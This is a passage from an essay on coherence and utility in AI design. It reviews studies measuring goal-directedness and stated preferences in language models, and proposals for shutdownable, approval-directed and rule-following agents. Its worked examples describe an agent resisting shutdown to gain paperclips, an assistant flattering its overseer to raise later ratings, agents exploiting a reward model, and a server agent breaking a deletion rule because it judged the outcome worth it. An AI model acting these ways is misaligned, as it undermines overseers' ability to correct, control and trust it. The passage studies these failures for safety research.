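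In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimeters tall, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters, and the model would average 17 if it used its abilities fully. If its towers average 16.5, it scores 0.75, because it gained 1.5 of the possible 2 centimeters. To work out what the model could achieve, the researchers separately ask it just to estimate one block's height, then simulate towers built by an agent that makes errors of the same size. A model that is bad at measuring can therefore still get a full score if it does its best.

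The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most models didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it," it did better, but not as well as it could have.

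The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests the score measures something stable about a model. But a low score could mean the model pursues tall towers weakly or that it pursues something else strongly. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish on time, which would discourage repeated measuring. Their method tests only the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

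### Choices between worded outcomes

Another approach is to ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and check whether the answers are consistent with each other. The largest early study of this kind was *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between two at a time. They asked each question in both orders, because a model may tend to pick whichever option comes first.

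They then fitted two numbers to each outcome, an average utility and a measure of how much it varies. With 500 outcomes, this gives 1,000 numbers to account for many choices from 124,750 possible pairs. They tested the fit on choices they hadn't used to find the numbers, and it was better for larger models. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices.

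These are real tests of coherence, unlike fitting a utility function to a complete history, because the wording fixes the outcomes in advance. The parrot counts as the same outcome whatever the alternative was, so the model can make circular choices, and they would count against it. The researchers rule out Herb's defense, that a different alternative makes a different outcome, when they decide what goes on the list.

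Mazeika and colleagues also found that in larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that such surveys overstate coherence. They took statements from the same list and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making seven-step ladders. One ladder might run from a slight recovery of an endangered species to a full one. They compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model values what changes along the ladder, it should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one when each is paired with the same statement.

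On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences passed. The pass rate ranged from 10.1%, for a model without the usual training as an assistant, to 80.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which version was better. Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest, but lowered it for GLM-4.5. The largest GPT-5.4 did worse than the middle one, so coherence doesn't simply grow with size.

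The test is strict, however. One answer in 20 can make a sequence fail, but a drop from 90% to 85% isn't a circular preference, since the model still usually picks the same option. The test can also be too easy, because a model that rejects every step of a ladder passes. Opus 4.6's rates changed little from step to step, and with reasoning on it had the smallest share of sequences with a reliable trend. Some of its high score may come from ignoring differences rather than ranking them consistently. The models' choices mostly followed the ladders, so the results seem to show a rough ranking with many local inconsistencies rather than no ranking.

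Amounts of money provide a more demanding test. If a person would pay up to $30 for a lamp and up to $50 for a chair, they should be willing to pay up to $20 to swap the lamp for the chair. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models for judgments like these about a person's preferences and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. This matters for software that uses such judgments to make choices on someone's behalf, but it is weaker evidence about the models' own preferences because the judgments are about somebody else's.

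### From answers to conduct

Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't show what a model does during a long task. Each answer is a single act, and the survey covers the results of events rather than how the model brings them about. A model could rank all 500 outcomes consistently and still follow fixed habits when it works, or have preferences mostly about its own conduct.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for a connection by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these answers are still only stated choices, much like those in the survey.

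Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, and these rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of choices held back from the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models, which were given no information about the prizes, judged which piece was better.

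Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because when the prompt stressed the competition's importance and urged the model to perform well, the resulting piece won 76.8% of the time.

The low-ranked outcomes were often good too, such as saving some number of lives, so a model might have tried equally hard for both. But the preferred outcomes didn't improve the writing even compared with a competition with no prize. The models don't seem to have ignored the prizes altogether, because their work got worse when the prize was something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no prize.

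Zhou and Ackerman conclude that strange preferences in surveys aren't necessarily a safety concern. This seems right for a model that writes essays, but it may not hold for one that makes decisions. They cite an earlier experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, with mixed results for task performance. An AI system that allocates medical supplies would choose between outcomes, as in the surveys, so a bias toward some nationalities might matter even if it never affects how well the system writes.

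Utilities may also predict behavior better when we infer them from similar behavior. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. These preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' own statements did. But the estimated preferences are specific to a task, so they don't show that a model pursues one set of goals everywhere.

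### Goals in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals fit its behavior, and we can always describe the goal in more detail. So they think researchers can measure only how well a system fits the model chosen for it.

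A mouse's goal is harder to infer from its behavior when there is a second mouse. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead the other. To tell which, we have to model what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

They also doubt that we can avoid these problems by looking inside the system, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then gave a classifier the networks' weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. But this is weak evidence about other ways of looking inside. We can reorder the units in a layer without changing what a network does, so networks that do the same thing can have very different weights. The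 task may be easier to identify from a network's activity while it runs.

The scores for the mice do support their main point, since the mouse that always goes left scores 0 or 0.69 depending on which utility functions we allow. But once two researchers agree on the class of utility functions, they calculate the same score from the same behavior. Mamou similarly said that transitivity is a real constraint once we have settled on a description. A practical question can often settle the description. For example, someone worried that a machine will gather computing power can measure how well that goal predicts its behavior without first deciding what the machine ultimately wants.

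Experiments can also separate some of the overlapping goals. We can offer the mouse a different cheese, or feed it first and see whether it still runs. If two goals predict the same behavior in every situation we care about, we don't need to tell them apart. But we may care about situations we can't safely create, such as one where a machine could take control of a power station. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest observing AI systems in realistic simulations instead, though they acknowledge that today's simulations may lose their relevance as people's uses of AI keep changing. They also accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

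Arghal and colleagues address the limits of behavioral tests by also examining the model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through grids to a goal square. In one set of grids, it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Its success at the first task alone might have suggested that it picked up the key only as a means to reach the goal.

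They then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity, so they could check whether wrong moves made sense on the reconstructed grid. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves, but many of the model's errors may come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

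The reconstruction is only approximate. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, compared with about 87% on the real one, so the real map predicted its behavior better. Finding a goal's location inside a model also doesn't show that the location guides its behavior. To test that, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's choice of moves changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text.

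## What designing for or against coherence amounts to

The people who build a system can choose what to train it for, and some of them ask whether an advanced system should be coherent at all. Given Dewey's proof, that question has almost no content if we take it literally. But people who argue about it usually disagree about something real, which we can split into five decisions.

- What the objective scores: later results, the system's own acts, or a person's approval of those acts.
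- The horizon: whether it counts results until the end of a task, until the end of the year, or forever.
- Whether the system computes a utility function, or follows rules and habits that an observer could describe with one.
- How the system weighs uncertainty: by averaging, or by giving extra weight to the worst cases, for example.
- Whether its preferences are complete, or leave some options unranked.

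The first three decisions don't affect whether the system satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The last two can.

### One deletion to prevent five

Suppose an AI system maintains a company's servers, and a rule forbids deleting any file without its owner's permission. The system notices a faulty cleanup script that has a 40% chance of running tonight. If the script runs, it will delete five files without permission. The system can prevent this only by deleting the script, whose owner is on a plane and can't give permission.

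A system that minimizes the expected number of violations deletes the script, because deleting it means 1 violation and leaving it means 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average. A system that checks each of its acts against the rule leaves the script alone. Both systems are coherent, because each maximizes some utility function over histories, but the difference between them presumably matters to the company.

Small changes to the utility function are enough to change the decision.

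| What counts against a history | Delete the script | Leave it | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every unauthorized deletion | −1 | −2 | Delete |
| Every unauthorized deletion before the end of the workday | −1 | 0 | Leave |
| Every unauthorized deletion by the system itself | −1 | 0 | Leave |
| Whether there is any unauthorized deletion | −1 | −0.4 | Leave |

The functions that favor leaving the script rank the options differently in other cases. Suppose the danger is instead a software update with a 40% chance of disabling the system's own check, after which the system would delete five files. A system that minimizes its own violations now deletes the update, again because one violation is fewer than the expected two. A system that only checks its present act still refuses to delete it. We could represent this refusal with a function that gives later violations less than half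 the weight of present ones, or with Dewey's function, which works whatever the numbers are.

How a system treats risk matters too. If the script had only a 15% chance of running, leaving it would mean 0.75 violations on average, so a system that averages would leave it. Buchak's cautious Rhoda, who squares the probability of each improvement, would value leaving it at −5 + 0.85² × 5 = −1.39, so she would delete it.

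Neither system is safer in every case. The system that checks only its own acts would let the script destroy a hospital's records, while the one that minimizes everybody's violations has a reason to take control of any program or person that might delete a file.

### Restating a rule as something to maximize

Moral philosophers have a similar debate about consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Consequentializing a rival theory means restating it in that form. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) does this by taking whatever the theory considers relevant to whether an act is right and making it relevant to how good the outcome is. The rule about files then becomes a ranking in which histories are worse if the system has broken the rule. Portmore argues that any plausible theory can be restated this way. *Consequentializing and Its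 Consequences* discusses a similar claim by James Dreier, who replied to Broome about Maurice.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, points out that if every moral theory could be restated as a form of consequentialism, consequentialism would have no content. Brown then defines consequentialism precisely and argues that several kinds of theory cannot be restated this way.

One source of resistance appears when two machines have the same rule, "don't delete files yourself." Suppose machine A deletes a file and B doesn't in the first history, while B deletes a file and A doesn't in the second. If the choice is A's, A should bring about the second history, and if it is B's, B should bring about the first. A single ranking can't put each history above the other, so we need a separate ranking for each machine, or we have to split the histories according to which machine had the choice.

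Dreier (1993) argues in *Structures of normative theories* that the distinction between agent-centered and agent-neutral theories matters more than the one between consequentialist and other theories. An agent-centered theory gives different people different aims, such as that each should keep their own promises, while an agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims. This distinction also seems more useful to a designer, because the system that counts every violation and the one that counts only its own both maximize something, but only the first will break the rule to stop the script.

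The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to the restated theories, including that they are gimmicky. A designer has a more practical concern. Two philosophical theories with the same verdicts agree in every case by definition, but a designer checks a restated rule against a limited number of cases and then gives it to a machine that will meet others. "Minimize your own violations" matches "never commit a violation" until a software update threatens to disable the check, when committing one violation to block the update could prevent more later.

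If the designer tries to prevent such trades by making each violation infinitely bad, the system can't compare a 40% chance of a violation with a certain one, because both are infinitely bad. A strict priority works better, under which the system first minimizes the chance of a violation and considers everything else only to break ties. Such a system violates continuity, because no benefit is large enough to justify even a tiny additional risk of a violation. It would abandon all its useful work to reduce that risk from one in a billion to zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a formal framework for objectives with strict priorities.

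Dietrich and List (2017) represent a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. This preserves the differences between theories. The relevant property for one of our systems is how many files will be missing without permission, while for the other it is whether the present act is an unauthorized deletion. A designer can describe both systems this way without deciding whether either counts as maximizing.

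### A reward that only acceptable histories earn

Leike and colleagues use a construction like Dewey's to defend a research program called reward modeling. A person gives feedback on a system's behavior, a second program (the reward model) learns to score behavior from this feedback, and the system learns to get high scores. They hope a good enough reward model would solve a class of problems that includes systems resisting being switched off or cheating when nobody is watching.

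To prove that a suitable reward exists, they define H as the set of histories in which the system behaves acceptably. Every few steps, the system receives a reward if and only if its history belongs to H. They say that any optimal policy for this reward produces a history in H with probability 1. Unlike Dewey's function, this reward doesn't single out one policy, because different acceptable histories can earn the same reward.

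The proof needs slightly more than the stated assumption that H isn't empty. It needs some policy that keeps the history in H however the world responds. Suppose H contains the histories in which nobody deletes a file without permission, but the faulty script might delete one no matter what the system does. Then H isn't empty, but no policy can guarantee a history in it. The requirement is easier to meet if H is defined by the system's own conduct.

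Leike and colleagues say it isn't enough for the right reward function to exist. The reward model may be too small to represent it, or learning it may take too much data. The model may also generalize wrongly from its examples, and the trained system may not do what the reward favors.

Suppose only 20 yes-or-no features of a situation matter. That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of situation. If people label 10,000 of them as acceptable or unacceptable, there are 2^1,038,576 ways to label the rest that agree with every example. The examples alone don't determine whether deleting is acceptable when the owner has given permission or merely when a confirmation box has appeared, so the reward that the model assigns depends on how it generalizes.

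Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on its scores. The scores rose while the agent's actual performance in the game fell sharply, because the agent had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. If people keep giving feedback during training, they can correct such mistakes as the agent finds them.

### Scoring conduct as well as results

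Steven Byrnes has suggested building a machine with some preferences about outcomes and others about something else, such as whether people stay in control while it works.

The server system, for example, could lose 1 point for each unauthorized deletion by anyone and 3 more for each one it commits itself. It would then lose 4 points by deleting the script and 2 by leaving it, so it leaves the script alone. If the script threatened 15 files, the system would lose 0.4 × 15 = 6 points by leaving it, so it would delete the script. This system satisfies all four axioms. Its designers have changed only the objective, and they can see when it will break the rule.

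One difficulty is that the system might find an act that does the same harm without counting as a deletion, such as replacing the script's contents with blank lines. Another is that, according to the internal competition argument, its preferences about results might eventually displace its other preferences.

Paul Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which looks less far ahead. It takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length, rather than trying to collect as much approval as possible over time. Suppose an assistant can give an honest answer that the overseer would rate 7 or a flattering one that the overseer would rate 5, but flattery would also raise the overseer's ratings of the next ten answers from 6 to 9. The approval-directed assistant gives the honest answer because it has the higher rating. An assistant that maximizes total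 approval flatters the overseer, because flattery gets a total of 5 + 90 = 95 and honesty gets 7 + 60 = 67.

Both assistants maximize a number and differ only in their horizon. Long-term plans can still influence an approval-directed system, because its overseer may approve an act as the first step of a good plan. If the overseer of an approval-directed server system would approve of deleting the script, the system deletes it.

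A designer who scores acts also gives up some surprising solutions, both good and bad. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce the behavior that leads to it. Feedback on individual acts often requires a person who already knows roughly what the best behavior looks like, and it rarely leads to strongly superhuman performance. They mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that no human would have recommended but that turned the game in its favor. An overseer rating moves one at a time might well have rejected it.

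### No preference about when shutdown comes

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where length means the time until shutdown. This changes the structure of an agent's preferences as well as their content. Among trajectories that end at noon, the agent may prefer those with more paperclips, but it has no preference between a trajectory that ends at noon and one that ends at midnight.

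The agent Thornley wants would have no preference between the two histories, even after a small improvement to one of them. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom forbids it. An indifferent agent would prefer the noon history if it had one extra paperclip, while an agent with a preferential gap would still choose between the two at random.

We don't want an agent that decides at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent never considers any shutdown time impossible, so its actual choices are between lotteries that include the same shutdown times. He argues that the agent will be neutral in those choices, meaning that it never gives up anything to make one shutdown time more likely than another. In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips chooses between allowing people to shut it down and giving up one paperclip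 to make early shutdown less likely.

| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both columns, so the neutral agent allows it.

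Thornley then extends neutrality to a rule that ranks all the lotteries the agent will face once deployed. The rule adds up the utilities for each shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete over all lotteries but complete over the ones it will face. The missing preferences matter mainly in training, where the agent learns from them to ignore the probabilities.

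However, the agent still violates independence in use. Suppose lottery X gives an 80% chance of 1 paperclip and early shutdown, and a 20% chance of 6 paperclips and late shutdown. Lottery Y gives a 20% chance of 1 paperclip and early shutdown, and an 80% chance of 5 paperclips and late shutdown. The neutral agent prefers X, because both lotteries give 1 paperclip if shutdown is early, and X gives more than Y if it is late. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the lottery it chose (heads) or 1 paperclip and late shutdown (tails). With the toss included, the average number of paperclips if shutdown is late is (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6 = 1.83 for X and (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9 = 2.78 for Y. So the agent prefers Y before the toss and X if the coin lands heads.

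Thornley acknowledges that a trader could exploit such an agent, and that the threat might lead it to change its preferences. He expects that changing them would be difficult, take a lot of resources and usually be easy for people to notice. This is a prediction about future machines that his proofs don't establish.

Neutral agents are also reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can work for $1 and have a 99% chance of staying on to earn $100 more, or steal $2 and have a 1% chance of staying on. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns it a dollar more for any given time of shutdown. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. This works only if the harm from the first theft is tolerable.

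### Testing the proposal on language models

*Towards shutdownable agents* (2026) describes experiments with this kind of training. An agent plays a series of rounds that look identical to it. In each round, its reward depends on how many coins it collects relative to the most it could have collected before its chosen shutdown time. The reward shrinks if the agent chose the same shutdown time in earlier rounds.

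Randomizing can't be the only best policy for an agent that remembers its history, but it can be for an agent that can't tell the rounds apart. Suppose there are two rounds, and the full reward in each is 1, or 1/2 if the agent repeats its earlier choice of shutdown time. An agent that always chooses the later time earns 1.5 in total, while one that tosses a coin each round earns 1.75 on average. The trainers are therefore maximizing an ordinary reward over the whole series, and this produces an agent with incomplete preferences in each round.

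The experimenters trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions of this kind. Training lowered the probability Qwen gave to the longer-running options from 99.5% to 48.7%. Both models still almost always avoided the options with fewer coins.

The experimenters then gave the models questions of a different kind, in which a model could give something up to make later shutdown more likely. After training, the average probability of doing this fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. It had been both models' most likely answer to more than half the questions, and that share fell to 1% or less. So the training carried over to a kind of choice it hadn't covered. But a neutral agent would never make this trade, and the models still made it fairly often. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was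 better for every shutdown time, which neutrality doesn't require.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions like these impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make systems perform worse. In the experiments, agents trained with the new method to move around small grids scored 11% to 18% higher on usefulness in unfamiliar grids than conventionally trained agents. These results don't settle the question, because the usefulness measure compares an agent only with what it could have collected before its chosen shutdown time, so it doesn't count what the agent loses by not caring how long it runs.

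Thorstad also examines an earlier theorem of Thornley's, which says that under certain conditions an agent will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about what it did to the button. Thorstad compares an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent might prefer to go on working unless someone asks it to stop. "Working after a request to stop" would then be a separate, worse outcome, much like Maurice staying home out of cowardice. An agent with these preferences can still satisfy the axioms.

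Thornley's worry about such an aversion is the practical one that training might not make it strong or general enough. But even a weak aversion makes resistance somewhat unappealing to the agent, and neutral agents won't sacrifice anything to delay shutdown. So designers could reasonably try to use both the aversion and neutrality.

### Whether gaps lead to losses

Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argued that no theorem shows that incomplete preferences always lead to avoidable losses. If they did, that would be a serious objection to Thornley's design. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. The theorem of Wald's that Yudkowsky relies on concerns policies that do worse than they could, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

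Gustafsson offers a money pump for preferential gaps. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and an extra dollar wouldn't change that. They might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album and a dollar for the egg, ending up a dollar poorer. EJT replies that they can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg, they would refuse to pay a dollar to get it back. Gustafsson holds that a rational choice shouldn't depend on options no longer available, but EJT sees no reason to expect machines to follow that principle.

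One commenter replied that the title was wrong, since the theorems exist and are relevant to coherence. The commenter also thought almost nobody claims that every advanced AI must satisfy the axioms exactly, since an AI might violate them in some tiny way that never matters. EJT answered that the target was the weaker claim that any agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will suffer an avoidable loss in at least some situation. EJT seems to be right about that claim. The commenter also asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem foolish, and Thornley's later proposal is an attempt to supply one.

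We can represent the egg owner as an expected-utility maximizer if the outcomes are histories, because "the egg minus a dollar, after giving up the egg" is then a separate outcome with its own utility. We can't if the outcomes are only the egg, the album and money, because no utilities for those reproduce the gap.

### For and against an explicit utility function

A designer who writes down a utility function has to decide how to trade one thing off against another, and other people can then inspect that decision. Leike and colleagues point out that learning the reward separately from the agent's behavior helps people tell whether a problem comes from a wrong reward or from an agent that has failed to follow it. People can also keep the reward and replace the agent with a better one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* notes that expected utility also lets designers say what they want without knowing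 how the environment works.

Averaging also keeps small risks from accumulating unnoticed. Suppose a rule lets a system perform any act that has at most a 1% chance of causing a serious failure. If the system performs 200 acts that each carry a 1% risk, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A system that weighs each act's risk against its benefit would refuse the acts whose benefit is too small to justify the risk. A rule could also limit the total risk, but then its designers are already adding up probabilities.

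*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against treating expected utility as the standard every advanced system should meet. People haven't ranked everything they care about, and a system with a complete ranking has to fill in the missing comparisons. It might then steer someone toward a career before they have a preference. Exact maximization is also computationally intractable for many utility functions, so real systems can only approximate it.

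The same paper shows how a complete ranking can give an assistant a reason to manipulate its user. Suppose the assistant expects 10 points when the user asks it to sort photos and 4 when the user asks it to find a bug. If its utility is the total over all requests, it gains by persuading the user to ask for photo sorting. The paper suggests adapting Thornley's idea so that the assistant has complete preferences among histories with the same sequence of requests, but no preferences between histories with different sequences.

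Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that there may also be ways to make systems with complete preferences safe, and that tools with limited tasks and running times may not need deliberate gaps in their preferences. They say it remains unclear how to build in such gaps at scale.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people are usually willing to make trade-offs within a single context, which is where a written utility function is most useful. Their objection applies most strongly to using one function for everything a person might ever ask for. But writing a function down doesn't guarantee that a trained system pursues it. The reward function that would best explain an agent's behavior may differ from the one used to train it, which Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap.

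The table shows which designs break an axiom when we define outcomes in the ordinary way, as results, acts and shutdown times, rather than as complete histories that include every refused alternative.

| Design | What it changes | Axiom it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count only the system's own violations | The objective | None |
| Add points for conduct to points for results | The objective | None |
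| Maximize approval of the present act | The objective and the horizon | None within a single choice |
| Strict priority for a rule | How it weighs uncertainty | Continuity |
| Buchak's rule with extra caution | How it weighs uncertainty | Independence |
| Thornley's neutral agent | Which options it compares, and how it weighs uncertainty | Completeness and independence |
| Preferences only within one sequence of requests | Which options it compares | Completeness |

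### Questions in place of "coherent or not?"

The company with the faulty script would learn more from asking its designers the following questions than from asking whether the system is coherent.

- Does the objective count everyone's violations or only the system's own? Would the system break the rule once to stop another program from breaking it twice?
- When does the counting stop? Does the answer change if the script runs next month instead of tonight?
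- How many threatened files would make the system delete the script? If no number would, how much useful work will it give up to make its own risk of a violation slightly smaller?
- Does the system treat a 15% risk of losing five files as equivalent to losing 0.75 of a file for certain? If not, could someone exploit the difference?
- Which options should the system leave unranked? When it faces two of them, does it choose at random, ask someone, or wait?
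- Does the system compute the written objective when it chooses, or did the objective only score its training? If it only scored the training, what has the system done in tests where following its old habits and following the objective require different acts?
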